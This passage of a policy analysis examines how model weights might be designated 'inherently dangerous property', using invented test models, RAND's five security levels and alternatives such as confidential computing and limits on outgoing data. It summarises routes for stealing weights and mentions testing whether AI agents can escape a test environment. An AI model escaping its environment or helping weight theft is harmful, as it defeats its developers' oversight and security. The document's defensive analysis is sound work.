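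## What would a narrow designation look like, and what are the alternatives?

The Department of Defense could avoid many of these problems by writing a separate rule for model weights instead of leaving each commander to apply the general definition of inherently dangerous property. The rule would have to settle seven questions, and every answer has a drawback.

| Question | Option | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
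| Who decides? | The on-scene commander | Cannot test a model, and may label everything on the site |
| | The President | Could use the label in a dispute with a company |
| | An expert agency | Needs scarce staff, and may come to depend on developers |
| | Congress | Far too slow to judge individual models |
| Whose tests count? | The developer's | The company judges its own product |
| | The government's | Officials may lack the skill, and may keep the results secret |
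| | Independent assessors' | Outsiders need access to secret and dangerous material |
| May officials consider commercial value? | Yes | The label may end up protecting a company's lead |
| | No | Officials must separate the danger of a file from its price |
| How long does it last? | Until someone removes it | It may outlive the danger |
| | A fixed term | Assessors must keep repeating their work |
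| What removes it? | An official's decision | Officials have little reason to hurry |
| | A free model catching up | Assessors must test new free models promptly |
| Who can challenge it? | Only the owner | The owner may like the label |
| | Rivals too | Rivals may try to learn secrets or cause delay |
| Which powers does it carry? | Security duties only | A guard may have to let a thief go |
| | Deadly force as well | Someone may die over a file that would have hurt nobody |

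### Who decides, and on what evidence

The decision would be safer if several bodies shared it. Congress could write the test and list the powers, an expert agency could judge each model, and the defense secretary could approve the result. A commander would then need to know only whether the site holds a designated model. Nuclear law similarly requires both an agency's findings and the President's assent to add a material.

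Congress may prefer to trust one official. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that grew out of a draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or deployment if the model presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". One person can act quickly, and the secretary could lift a mistaken suspension a week later. The arrangement is therefore tolerable for suspensions, but it is a poor basis for a rule on shooting people, because a shooting can't be undone.

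A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would strengthen the classified benchmark in the June 2026 executive order. The Department of Defense would designate federally funded research centers as outside assessors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would publish criteria. These centers already handle secret work and do not sell AI models, so they would also suit the testing needed to designate weights. The best assessor may depend on the danger. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a Senate aide suggests that tests for biological or nuclear weapons risks might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be able to judge whether AI agents can escape a test environment.

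The criteria should be public even if some of the tests are not. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration's framework for testing models was still unpublished in October, so it was unclear which models it covered. The Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño* (2026) objects that a voluntary, unpublished framework won't reassure anyone. That objection is much stronger when a designation could lead to a shooting. Assessors could publish the criteria and their conclusion while withholding details that would help an attacker.

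The rule could forbid officials from designating a model because of what it cost or because losing it would help a competitor. Officials could still count the expense to the owner as a reason against designation.

### How the label ends

Open-weight models catch up quickly, so a label needs an end date, but a short term alone is not enough. If officials renew a 90-day label on day 90 and an open-weight model catches up on day 93, roughly the gap Raschka measured in December, the label would last another 87 days with little left to protect.

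The rule could therefore also end a designation as soon as assessors confirm that an open-weight model does as well on the tests behind it. Anyone, including a rival, could request the comparison by naming an open-weight model, and assessors would have perhaps two weeks to answer. That would be much faster than the five years it took to remove *Brucella* from the list of select agents. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so a company in Beijing could end an American designation by releasing a comparable model. That result is uncomfortable but correct, because guarding the American weights would no longer keep the capability from anyone.

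An owner who disputes the finding itself should be able to ask for reconsideration and then go to a judge who can see the secret evidence. It is unclear whether weights are speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. A label that affected only theft would restrict speech much less than a license, but it could still harm an owner who wanted to publish the model, so prompt review is worthwhile.

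The powers that come with a designation should be granted in steps, because officials with only a drastic power will either overuse it or do nothing. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) cites the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's two models in June. A designation could automatically bring strict storage rules and exit searches, but require a separate written finding for deadly force.

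### A draft test and three invented models

Under a narrow rule, a set of weights would qualify only if all of the following were true:

1. Independent assessors have tested the model without its safeguards and seen all of the developer's evidence.
2. They can name a specific way in which a thief could use it to kill or seriously injure people.
3. In controlled trials, attempts at a harmless stand-in for that attack usually succeeded with the model and usually failed with the best open-weight model.
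4. Everything else the attack requires is easier to get than the model's help.
5. The thief could read and run the stolen copy.

The fourth condition replaces imminence with something assessors can examine. It is looser than "would create an imminent threat", so the department would have to amend the directive, which it could do by adding such weights to the directive's examples.

The three models below, and all their results, are invented.

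| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task in the trial | Trained teams make a harmless virus | The model takes over hardened company networks | Trained teams make a harmless virus |
| Success with the model | 12 of 20 teams | 9 of 10 networks | 14 of 20 teams |
| Success with the best open-weight model | 11 of 20 teams | 1 of 10 networks | 2 of 20 teams |
| Named way to cause deaths | Yes | No | Yes |
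| Other things the attacker needs | Fairly easy to get | Unknown | Fairly easy to get |
| Does it qualify? | No | No | Yes |

Alder fails the third condition. It may be very dangerous, but a thief could do almost as much harm with a free model. The sensible response is to screen DNA orders and prepare for outbreaks, which would help protect against misuse of either model.

Birch fails the second condition, even though it has a larger advantage over free models than Cedar does. The assessors showed that it can take over company networks, but not that anyone would be hurt. That could change if an exercise with real hospital emergency plans showed that one person using Birch could close every emergency department in a city at once, and that a person using the free model could not. Until then, the case for guarding Birch is mostly about protecting money and secrets, which justifies strong computer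 security but not shooting anyone.

Cedar qualifies. The difference between 14 and 2 successes is 60 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 30 to 77, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few teams. But Cedar would fail the fourth condition if the attack needed a pathogen that only a few secure laboratories hold, and it would lose the label if a new open-weight model helped 13 of 20 teams. A thief who took an encrypted drive without the key would not have a usable copy. No published trial has shown that a real model is like Cedar.

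Even for Cedar, deadly force would make sense only if the site also kept the weights on clearly marked drives, so that a guard could recognize one, and off any outside network, because otherwise the thief might already have sent a copy. A site that met both conditions would be so hard to steal from that guards would rarely, if ever, need to shoot.

### RAND's five security levels

A guard at the door can't stop most ways of stealing weights. RAND lists 38 of them, and only seven involve unauthorized physical access, including planted devices, armed break-ins and military takeovers. Most of the others exploit software, passwords, suppliers or staff. These numbers don't show how often attackers use each route, and a bribed employee might also carry a drive past a guard. But a remote attack lets a thief stay in another country, which makes it the most likely choice for a foreign intelligence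 service.

RAND based its five security levels on the attackers that each should stop. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Access controls and multifactor authentication |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, in guarded data centers |
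| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, and software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of security |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, and eight independent layers |

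Public estimates of where laboratories stand are informed guesses. Writing in *Security* in May, Thiergart (2025) thought most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving toward level 3. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them broadly at level 3, with some measures closer to level 4. Anthropic, for example, allowed only approved programs to run and limited outgoing data, but it enforced the data limit through its network, while level 4 requires enforcement in hardware.

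If those estimates are right, they weaken the argument for an "inherently dangerous" label. Terrorist groups are the thieves most likely to want to kill people, and level 3 is meant to stop them. The thieves who could still steal the model are mostly states, which are more likely to want it for spying, military planning or their own AI industry.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because RAND warns that most advanced attackers go undetected for years. RAND also reports that a leading model had leaked at least once, and perhaps twice, by 2024. In April 2026, an unauthorized group reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. The group didn't need the model's weights, so protecting them with armed guards or encryption would not have stopped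 it.

### Making the levels mandatory

The government could require a higher security level for more dangerous models. Birch might need level 4, for example, and Cedar the highest level that engineers can build. Such a rule would directly target remote theft without requiring proof that a particular thief would kill anyone. RAND also studied how regulators enforce security in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. It found that a regime needs a capable lead institution, clear requirements, compliance checks and a means of enforcement. Voluntary company policies are weakest on compliance checks and enforcement.

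Level 5 is the hardest to require because nobody has built it. RAND judged in 2024 that it was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Some of the people who defined the levels later called for a national sprint toward it in a proposal published by the Institute for Progress. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on government rules for secret facilities, including shielded rooms that stop electronic signals from leaking.

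Thiergart, who helps lead an industry group of about 40 people working on level 5, warns that parts of the government's approach would not suit AI companies. Many of the companies' engineers are foreign citizens, security clearances take too long, and few staff would move to a remote site in the desert. It is also unclear whether a company could serve customers from a level 5 system. A law that required level 5 immediately could therefore stop the most capable models from being useful. A deadline of a few years would be more realistic.

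Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the federal government must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to companies as a business decision. Their focus on the President makes sense if speed matters most, because a President can offer threat intelligence or set terms for federal contracts without waiting for Congress. However, binding every developer would probably take a statute.

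Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, offered principles for such a statute in October. Under the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write enforceable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and covered models would need an independent audit before release. NIST could include weight security in those standards. But an audit before release may come too late, because thieves can steal a model while its developer is still using it internally. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends starting with internal models, some of which have no safeguards.

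The framework came without legislative text, and Roll Call reported that the penalties were still undecided. Cato's response, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026), argues that a federal law must override state rules because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing. The argument is reasonable for weights, since a developer may keep copies in several states. But if Congress overrode state security rules before NIST had finished its own, developers might temporarily have no binding standard.

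Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to designate the whole AI sector as critical infrastructure, mainly to improve coordination and the sharing of information about attacks. Despite the similar name, this would not place weights in the directive's class of "national critical infrastructure" or let anyone shoot to protect them. The designation could help against remote theft if a company that detects an intruder quickly warns the others.

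### Examiners, licenses, penalties and encryption

| Measure | Does it work against remote theft? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Inherently dangerous" label | Hardly at all | There is usually nobody for a guard to stop |
| Mandatory security levels | Yes | Level 5 does not exist yet |
| Resident federal examiners | Indirectly, by finding gaps before thieves do | They add people and accounts for attackers to target |
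| Export licenses | Very little | A thief does not apply for one |
| Criminal penalties | Mostly by deterring insiders | Foreign intelligence officers rarely face trial |
| Encryption during use | Yes | An intruder may still be able to use the model in place |

Resident examiners would make mandatory security levels more credible. An examiner who works at a company every day can notice a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, which an annual audit might miss. Examiners would not need to read the weights to do this, so giving them full access to the models would create an unnecessary risk.

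Export licenses regulate what the owner does with the weights. They could keep copies out of foreign data centers with weak security, leaving thieves fewer targets. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Theft also puts the weights beyond the owner's control, so a license can help only before a theft.

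Heavier criminal penalties would matter most to employees and contractors, who live within reach of American courts. They would matter much less to China's government. In testimony to a congressional commission, Lohn (2026) said the Chinese government treats hacking as one of many tools for acquiring US technology, along with buying data from vendors and collecting it in transit.

Technical measures come closest to making a stolen copy useless. Ordinary encryption leaves the weights exposed while the model runs. Confidential computing reduces that exposure by decrypting them only inside a protected part of the chip. The owner's system releases the key after the chip proves that it is running approved software, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine finds only encrypted data.

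RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing was an important next step, though not ready for everyday use. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists and industry leaders to rank ways of improving AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. Some of the researchers work for a company that sells security testing and audits to AI laboratories, but that conflict of interest is more relevant to their support for audits than to these two measures.

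A limit on outgoing data is simpler. If hardware let only one megabyte per second leave a group of servers, copying out a terabyte of weights would take about 11.6 days, compared with a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. The limit would still let roughly 250,000 tokens of text per second reach customers. Some of RAND's experts considered this measure extremely useful, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work.

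None of these protections for the file would stop rivals from copying a model through its answers or learning how its developer trained it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that an employee can pass some of it on in a brief conversation. A state that learned enough this way could train a comparable model without stealing any weights.
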